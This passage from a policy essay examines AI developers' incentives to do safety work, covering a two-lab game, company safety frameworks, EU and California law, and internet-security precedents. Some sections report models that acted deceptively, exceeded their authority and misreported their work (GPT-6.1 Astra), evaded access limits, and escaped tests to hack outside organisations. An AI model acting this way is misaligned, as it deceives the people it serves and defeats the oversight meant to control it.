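Customers push both ways. Many want a model that stays within its instructions, but they also want the best one available.

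Courts can make a developer pay for harm it has caused, which gives it a reason to prevent ordinary accidents. The threat is weaker for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it has.

### Two labs and the temptation to skip

Rivalry can outweigh all of these advantages, as a simple example with invented numbers shows. Two labs earn 10 each, and each must decide whether to do some safety work:

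- The work costs a lab 2.
- A lab that skips it takes 4 from a rival that doesn't, for instance by releasing a stronger model sooner.
- Each lab that skips it puts an expected loss of 3 on both labs, because an accident at one would damage trust in the whole industry.

| | Lab B does the work | Lab B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A does the work | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 11 |
| Lab A skips it | A gets 11, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

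A lab that skips the work alone gets 10 + 4 − 3 = 11, and its careful rival gets 10 − 2 − 4 − 3 = 1. If both do the work, each gets 8, and if both skip it, each gets 4. Whatever Lab B does, Lab A gains 3 by skipping. It gets 11 instead of 8 if B is careful, and 4 instead of 1 if B isn't. Lab B faces the same choice, so both skip and end up with 4 each instead of 8, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

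The shift of 4 between the labs causes the problem. Without it, a lab that skipped the work would save 2 but incur an expected loss of 3, so each lab would do the work unprompted.

A registrar that must pay 2 to sign, and gains nothing by it, will decline whatever its rivals do. The outcome looks the same as with the labs, but the remedy is different. Any payment above 2 would persuade the registrar, which has no reason of its own to want a rule. Each lab would need a payment or penalty of more than 3, but both would welcome a rule that bound them equally, because it would raise their earnings from 4 to 8.

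AI executives do talk as if they were in the labs' position. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that common safety standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by TechCrunch.

The labs' problem is also worse than the one Ozment and Schechter described for DNSSEC, where joining becomes worthwhile once enough others have joined. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) similarly treats the adoption of stricter research standards as a coordination problem in which the first mover is at a disadvantage. In the two-lab example, though, a lab still does better by skipping the standard after its rival has adopted it, so a temporary push to get both labs started would not produce lasting adoption.

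It helps that real labs make this choice repeatedly, because Lab B can respond to a skip by skipping in the next round. Lab A earns 8 per round if neither lab skips, 11 if it skips alone, and 4 if both skip. If it skips alone for one round and then faces one round of retaliation, it earns 15 instead of 16. But if Lab B takes two rounds to notice, one round of retaliation is too little, because Lab A earns 26 instead of 24. The threat therefore works best when labs can quickly see what their rivals are doing. It fails if a lab expects a short lead to become permanent, as it might if its models could speed up its own research.

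More generally, a lab whose rival skips the work will do it only if its own expected loss from skipping exceeds the cost of the work plus the business it would give up. In the table, that means a loss of more than 6. Nobody has published all three amounts for a real company. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives part of the cost and puts OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in extra computing. The table counts losses to the public only where lawsuits or lost trust turn them into losses for the labs.

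### Whom one careful firm protects

A signed domain protects its visitors if their resolvers check signatures, whether or not other domains are signed. In AI, however, one lab's precautions do not protect the public from another lab's model. If nine labs' models refuse to help someone make a pathogen and a tenth lab's model agrees, the attacker can use the tenth.

For this kind of misuse, the weakest safeguards on any sufficiently capable model matter most. If 60% of AI developers adopted a safety standard, the public could therefore remain almost as exposed as before, whereas signing 60% of domains would protect most of them. Everyday accidents are more like DNSSEC, because a lab that stops its own agents from breaking into other companies' systems prevents those break-ins even if its rivals do nothing. Accidents so severe that a single one would be a catastrophe are closer to the pathogen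 case.

A leading lab's safeguards can still give defenders time to prepare. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a lab finds that its newest model can break into some widely used software, it could withhold that ability, which might give engineers several months to fix the flaws before an open-weight model catches up. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that coalitions are usually better placed than individual companies to address AI risks.

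### Policies that make exceptions for rivals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic address careless rivals in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 version, says that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it.

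The condition about overall risk may be easier to meet than it looks. Once one dangerous system is on the market, a second similar one may add little risk, so a company could conclude in good faith that relaxing its safeguards would hardly matter. Several companies could reach the same conclusion in turn, and staying more protective than the rival would then only require being slightly more careful than the least careful firm.

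In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks, but by August the company was rewriting it.

Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

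The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. An appendix covers three situations involving competitors, which leaves a fourth without a firm promise.

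| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads in highly capable models | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
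| It is in a close race with a careless competitor | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

"Highly capable" is a demanding threshold. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has probably helped double the pace of progress.

The situation left uncovered in the last row is the one where the careful lab in the example gets 1. However, if Anthropic goes ahead mainly because its models add little to the risk that others already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what Anthropic has done to seek regulation.

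These clauses are weak evidence of motive. A company that wants to be careful as long as others are would write one, and so would a company that wants an excuse ready. Their conduct after invoking the clause could distinguish them, because the first company would publish its evidence about the rival and restore its own safeguards once the rival improved.

The clauses can even support cooperation, because a lab has less to gain from relaxing its safeguards first if it knows its rivals will do the same. In the example, this works only if the rivals find out soon enough.

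A developer can also move a threshold as its models approach it. Constantin reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework after its Astra model came close to the threshold for critical hacking ability. Three of Anthropic's four revisions between April and July 2026 changed how it defined a capability threshold. In July it specified that the threshold for automated AI research would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic says this threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. That is sensible, but any change to a threshold looks less trustworthy when it comes from the company that has to stay below it.

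### Agreeing on a common limit

An agreement would get the labs in the example to 8 each if they could check each other's compliance. In October, Altman presented three proposals for slowing development to OpenAI staff. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree on one would be even harder than working out how to do it.

The measure is already disputed. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that the companies' figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic's models split the same text into more tokens (the pieces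 in which models read text) than OpenAI's do.

For illustration, suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 700 on a logarithmic scale. One model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250:

700 ÷ 1,000 = 0.70, but 700 ÷ 1,250 = 0.56

Pachocki expects major new capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. By this measure, the second model seems to be well past that point, although it is no better at prediction.

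Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that difference, but other problems would remain. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses some of what models gain from reasoning step by step. OpenAI also calculated its published figures on its private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too prone to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse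 than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authority and one of reporting what it had done.

The decision had a commercial cost. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic, the same shift of business as in the two-lab example. OpenAI also had to drop the model a day before its annual developer event. But it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it lost time rather than the whole investment.

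OpenAI could have held the model back for several reasons besides protecting the public:

- **Product quality.** Customers would soon notice an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work.
- **Politics.** The news came a day before AI executives met President Trump, as Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, points out. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, however, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date.
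- **Publicity.** Jackson expected people to say that OpenAI was trying to excite investors, but he saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.
- **Limited capacity.** Earlier that month OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to Siddiqui. A company that can't serve more customers loses less by delaying a launch.

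OpenAI's decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up a planned release when no law requires it to. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would do the same when only strangers were at risk, because this fault also made the product worse. A better test would be a model that did exactly what customers asked but could also help one of them make a weapon. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should be making it.

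OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, and says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In one of the incidents before the pause, an agent got around limits on its internet access and used a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model and said that no safety incident had prompted it. 凤凰网 reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, but *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the release. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January.

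This is better evidence than the Astra case that a developer will accept a disadvantage before an accident forces it to. The two-lab example implies that Anthropic would not slow down alone. But six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic announced it alongside a proposal for laws that would slow its competitors too. Amodei may have been trying to change the rules developers compete under as well as to set an example.

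It is also unclear how much of the delay was voluntary. Earlier in November, Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy ahead of its stock-market listing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The listing gives Anthropic a reason to look responsible to investors, but also to avoid falling behind competitors.

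### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese developer that made no promise in Seoul, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. To limit misuse, the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's scores on hacking tests.

Moonshot releases its Kimi models with open weights, so people can run them on their own computers, where Moonshot cannot monitor their use or withdraw the models. Moonshot chose to filter the training data, which suits an open-weight model because Bengio and colleagues consider filtering the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Someone could still try to train the model in the missing skills.

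The case weakens the assumption that developers who stay outside the voluntary agreements will ignore safety. Moonshot may have wanted to protect the public, or to avoid blame when someone used its model in an attack. The filter may also have driven away few customers, since most people don't choose a model for its ability to attack computers. The filter would be harder to explain as good business if Moonshot had accepted a similar loss in general programming ability, which customers pay for.

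## Whether uptake rises without payment, defaults or law

Twelve AI developers published safety frameworks before any law required one. METR had counted all twelve by March 2025, and the first legal duties began in the EU that August. The count was still twelve in 2026. Publishing a document costs far less than thorough testing and outside checks of the results, so we can't infer from these frameworks whether developers will voluntarily do the other two.

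DNSSEC gives little reason to expect uptake to rise without payment, defaults or law. Signing rose where registries paid for it or large registrars made it the default. In .com, where the registry pays registrars nothing for signing and few registrars sign by default, signing stopped at about 4%. Some authorities also ordered organisations to sign.

### What orders to sign achieved

In August 2008, the month after Kaminsky's disclosure, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to adopt DNSSEC. It set deadlines of January 2009 for signing .gov and December 2009 for signing the agencies' own domains. The registry signed .gov a few weeks late, but the agencies took years to sign their domains.

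| Date | Federal domains signed |
|---|---|
| Early 2010, just after the deadline | about 20% |
| Spring 2012 | about 60% |
| 2017 | about 90% of the most visited sites |

The first two figures come from Secure64, a company that sold DNSSEC products, and the third from a think tank that checked only popular sites, so the three aren't strictly comparable. Still, the order clearly worked in the end. In Mastiyev's 2026 sample, only 34% of government domains outside this mandate had DNSSEC. The order set no fine for missing the deadline, but the office that issued it also oversees agencies' budgets. Few standards bodies have that kind of power over the people they want to persuade.

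ICANN's rule worked faster because it was a condition of entry. Since 2012, companies have had to sign their zone to run a new generic top-level domain, and by 2023, 92% of all top-level domains were signed. The rule did not require owners to sign the domains registered under these, and most didn't. APNIC put the signed share that year at 4.3% in .com and 5.3% in .net. Both predate the rule, but signing doesn't seem much more common under newer top-level domains, since Whisper put the share across all generic ones at 4.7% in 2025.

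ICANN made one rule for registrars, the layer below registries. Its 2013 contract requires them to pass on a DS record when a customer asks. A few years later, Chung and colleagues tried this with 20 large registrars, and nine gave them no way to do it. A registry must show ICANN a signed zone before it can open a new top-level domain, but a registrar could ignore its duty until a customer complained, and few customers knew enough to complain.

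### How HTTPS spread without a law

HTTPS is the best example of a security standard that spread across the web without a general law requiring it. Two changes in the 2010s made it cheaper to adopt and more embarrassing for sites to ignore.

The first was Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015. A program on the web server requests a certificate, proves control of the domain by publishing a file that Let's Encrypt specifies, installs the certificate and renews it before it expires. The site owner pays nothing and doesn't need to understand the process. Hosting companies could run the program for all their customers at once, and many did by default.

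The second was a series of warnings in browsers. From January 2017, Google's Chrome labelled unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for a password or card number. In July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page. The percentages below, published by Let's Encrypt, are the share of pages that Firefox users loaded over HTTPS.

| Date | Pages loaded over HTTPS | Event |
|---|---|---|
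| December 2015 | about 40% | Let's Encrypt opens to the public |
| December 2016 | about 50% | – |
| January 2017 | – | Chrome's first warnings |
| June 2017 | 58% | – |
| July 2018 | – | Chrome warns on all unencrypted pages |
| December 2018 | 77% | – |
| February 2020 | 81% | – |

HTTPS gained about ten percentage points in 2016, before the first warning, and about 27 in the two years after it, a modest acceleration to between 13 and 14 points a year. Free certificates and hosting defaults probably caused much of the rise, and the curve can't show how much the warnings added.

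The warnings did change what happened to site owners who did nothing. Before 2017, an unencrypted site looked normal to visitors, but afterwards they could see that something was wrong with it. More than half of all browsing took place in Chrome, and site owners couldn't choose which browser their visitors used, so Google could put this pressure on almost every website. The warnings caused Google little trouble because its own sites already used HTTPS. By contrast, Google had not signed google.com with DNSSEC, so a warning about unsigned domains would have appeared on its own home page.

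HTTPS spread without a law, but it had defaults, sponsors who paid for the certificates, and a private company that could penalise those who held out.

### Who has that power over AI developers

Cloud providers come closest to the browser makers' position. Training and running a frontier model takes huge data centres, and several leading developers rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A provider could refuse to host any model that no outside auditor had examined. But all three build models of their own, and they have invested in developers that rent from them. They also face the same problem as the developers, since a provider that insisted on audits could lose business to one that didn't.

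Large buyers can set conditions too. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules, outlines a scheme in which federal agencies could use AI only from authorised developers. The scheme would cover only companies that want government contracts, and Mitch and colleagues expect very strict requirements to deter some of them. The Orange Book's purchasing rule also had a limited effect, creating little demand for systems more secure than it required.

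Insurers currently have the least power. They can charge a careless developer more only if the developer wants insurance and they are willing to sell it, and some already exclude harm caused by AI from their policies.

The US government showed in June 2026 that it can stop a release. According to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, an export control directive on 12 June in effect suspended Anthropic's model Fable 5. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials who oppose regulation in public admit in private that the government can't stay out entirely.

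That is more power than Google had over websites, but the government used it less predictably. Chrome's rule was simple and Google announced it months ahead, so site owners knew how to avoid the label. Third Way calls the handling of AI releases "opaque and ad hoc". Developers can't easily prepare for a directive if they don't know what will trigger it, so the June interventions probably did less to raise everyday standards than a milder but predictable penalty would.

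### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Those with the most advanced models must assess and reduce severe risks, including cyberattacks, loss of human control, and help with biological or chemical weapons. A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines must prove its compliance with the law some other way. A signatory must maintain a safety framework and send every update to the EU's AI Office.

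*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, lists 21 companies that have signed in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and Nvidia, which joined the September accord in Washington, are not on the list, and neither are Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

The list overlaps only partly with the companies that had made earlier promises. Of the 12 developers with published frameworks, six signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and five (G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and Nvidia) did not sign. Mistral signed the code, but by December 2025 it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. If one of its models is advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, Mistral must now have a framework. The public might never see it, because the code requires Mistral to give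 it to the AI Office, not to publish it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models, order safeguards, and take a model off the European market. It can also impose fines, which WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives as up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage takes over at a turnover of €500 million:

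€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore face a fine of €1.2 billion, which is enough to matter to any developer.

The Commission has so far asked questions. Before August it relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and it still describes these as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. In that case, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), it is unclear whether the Act even covers a model that escapes while the company is still testing it.

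*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since. Three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, want the Commission to use evaluations, market removal and fines. They also object that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Checking those declarations would take staff, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

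### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the EU's. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's.

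There is some evidence that SB 53 has already changed what companies publish. Anthropic first issued its compliance document in December 2025, the month before the law took effect. Zhu found that Anthropic's commitment to explain updates to the document within 30 days follows the law's wording almost exactly. Anthropic is very unlikely to have chosen both that wording and that month without the law.

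But a justification can leave out a commitment that the developer has dropped. Zhu therefore argues that the law should require a list of changes. His study found that companies that listed more changes had fewer unannounced ones.

According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, SB 53 also did not cover the first big incident after it took effect, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, regards its narrower scope as a mistake. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

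California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the state considers OpenAI's safety claims deceptive. Prosecutors could have sued over nuisance and deception without SB 53, so the case is poor evidence about whether the new law works.

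A voluntary promise can have legal consequences, because a company that advertises its safety practices may have to defend the description in court. That should make companies more careful to do what they say, but it could also lead their lawyers to advise them to promise less.

The ICANN rule and SB 53 seem to have a similar weakness, though this is an inference. ICANN got registries to sign their zones, but signing of the domains under them hardly increased. California can get developers to publish frameworks and follow them, but the developers still decide what goes in them. ARI argues more broadly that no existing law, and no proposal it had seen, requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

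### Where the bills in Congress stand

The federal government still relies on self-regulation, as Duball noted when the companies signed the September accord. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law the same week. Khan (2026) examines the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

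By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
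| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models |

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which improves the chances of some law passing, but President Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if the act passed early in 2027, developers would work mainly under voluntary promises and state laws until well into 2028.

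### What rules achieved in other industries

In the RAND study, the American power grid comes closest to a before-and-after test. In 1965 a failure in Ontario cut off electricity to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, and the industry responded by setting up voluntary reliability standards. Some companies never fully followed them. A careless utility could cause blackouts for its neighbours, so the industry's standards body eventually asked Congress for the authority to punish offenders. Congress granted it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

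The utilities' record weakens the case for expecting voluntary standards to reach full adoption on their own, because utilities had a much stronger reason to cooperate than registrars did and had decades to do it. AI developers might move faster after an accident of their own, but utilities still fell short after theirs.

Payment cards are a better precedent for voluntary standards. The industry responded to card fraud by writing its own security standard and applying it to merchants and banks without waiting for a law. The card companies had power similar to Chrome's, because a shop that can't take cards loses customers immediately.

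Rules with legal force have also gone wrong, usually because nobody maintained or enforced them properly. Mitch and colleagues give several examples.

| Field | Who sets the rules | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Health records | Federal government | Investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose |
| Chemical plants | Federal government | Officials left the cybersecurity guidance unrevised for over a decade, and the legal authority lapsed in 2023 |
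| Cloud services for agencies | Federal government | Approvals took so long that some agencies used unapproved services |
| Payment cards | Industry | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses passed |

At one point the health regulator was down to 60 investigators for the entire American health system. The EU's 36 evaluators have far fewer companies to watch, but each case is likely to be much harder.

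The rules for nuclear power are stricter, because an operator needs a licence that requires safeguards before it can run a reactor. This makes compliance a condition of entry, as ICANN's rule does for new top-level domains. The MONITOR Act would do something similar for AI models.

For AI, Mitch and colleagues expect government-enforced standards to achieve the most security and compliance but also to burden companies most. They rate self-regulation lowest on security, compliance and burden. These ratings are judgements, and the researchers had too little public data on how secure the regulated companies were to say which regime works best. They were also studying protection against theft and sabotage, which is only part of AI safety.

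### The case for staying voluntary

Supporters of voluntary standards argue the practice is too young to write into law. In the Washington Examiner, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns against rigid rules that could stifle AI before people understand its benefits. In October he welcomed the September accord as "in many ways a positive step", though he thought it left questions open (Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

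DNSSEC is a good example for this side. If a government had ordered everyone to deploy the 1997 version, operators would have spent years installing a design that the IETF replaced in 2005. The chemical plants had a similar problem with outdated guidance. AI testing methods are changing much faster than either, and experts still disagree about what a test has to show.

Rules can also protect companies that are already ahead. A large developer can hire a compliance department, while a start-up may have to take people off its product to do the same work. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and add that strict rules could favor foreign competitors that don't have to follow them.

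A third argument is speed. When the White House announced the first voluntary commitments, ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right* (2023) argued that such promises can be written and improved much faster than laws. Companies have since revised their frameworks often, but Zhu found that they dropped or loosened many commitments along the way.

Critics of self-regulation put more weight on that record. ARI argues that in the past two years each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments, with no outside standard to stop it. Third Way points out that a developer can leave a voluntary testing scheme at any time, and that the government's testing centre has a budget of only $15 million. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the September accord needs binding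 enforcement or federal oversight. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission also called for mandatory testing, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

The argument that practices are still immature is strong against laws that prescribe a particular test, but much weaker against SB 53, which lets developers choose their own methods and change them within the month. A duty to report incidents doesn't lock developers into a method either. Mandating the 1997 version of DNSSEC would have been unwise, but requiring registries to publish their outages would have done no harm and might have helped engineers fix the protocol sooner.

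Whether a rule favors incumbents depends on who has to comply. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up avoids most of the compliance cost. A rule requiring government approval for every capable model, whoever made it, would be more of a barrier to start-ups.

The incumbents' own support for rules is harder to interpret. Axios reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want outsiders to test frontier models before release. In the two-lab example, each lab would welcome a rule that bound both, so the incumbents' support could be sincere. But a company that wanted to shut out smaller rivals would ask for the same thing. The details of their proposals reveal more than the support itself, particularly whether the proposals would exempt small developers and let the regulator overrule large ones.

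Developers also won't necessarily be left alone if adoption stays voluntary. The June directives came from an administration that prefers light regulation. Londoño, who generally wants less regulation, criticised the government's voluntary testing scheme in August for being invitation-only and keeping its results secret (Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño* (2026)). He asked how the public could know a model was safe, and whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable once the government had approved the model. Supporters of mandatory testing would ask similar questions.

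### Comparing the same companies before and after a duty

Much of this argument rests on comparing industries that differ in almost every way. A better test would follow the same AI developers as legal duties take effect. That is now possible, because they were publishing frameworks before the law required them to, and Zhu has released a dated collection of every version he could retrieve.

California's 30-day rule is the easiest duty to test. Researchers could check whether each developer explained the revisions it made before and after 1 January 2026. xAI explained none of the four revisions that Zhu traced, so dating those would be a simple start. Any made after 1 January would suggest that the law had not yet changed the behaviour of a company it was meant to cover.

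Improvement alone wouldn't prove that the law caused it, since public concern about AI was growing at the same time. The same companies make promises that SB 53 doesn't require, such as giving outside researchers access to their models, and these could serve as a comparison. If companies began explaining their revisions while their voluntary promises did not improve, the law would be the likely cause. If both improved, something else was probably responsible, and supporters of voluntary standards would have a strong argument.

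The first half of 2026 is the best period for judging the effect of California's law, because the Hugging Face hack in July gave every developer a new reason to look careful and the September accord gave six of them another. The EU's enforcement powers began within days or weeks of the hack, so either could have caused a change in behaviour that August. Researchers should also start the "before" period well back in 2025, because Anthropic's compliance document shows that at least one company prepared early.

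Any estimate would be imprecise with only seven developers to compare, but a duty that worked should still have a visible effect on most of them. It would be harder to observe whether the companies also test more thoroughly or delay more releases. Researchers would need internal company records from the years before and after the duty began.
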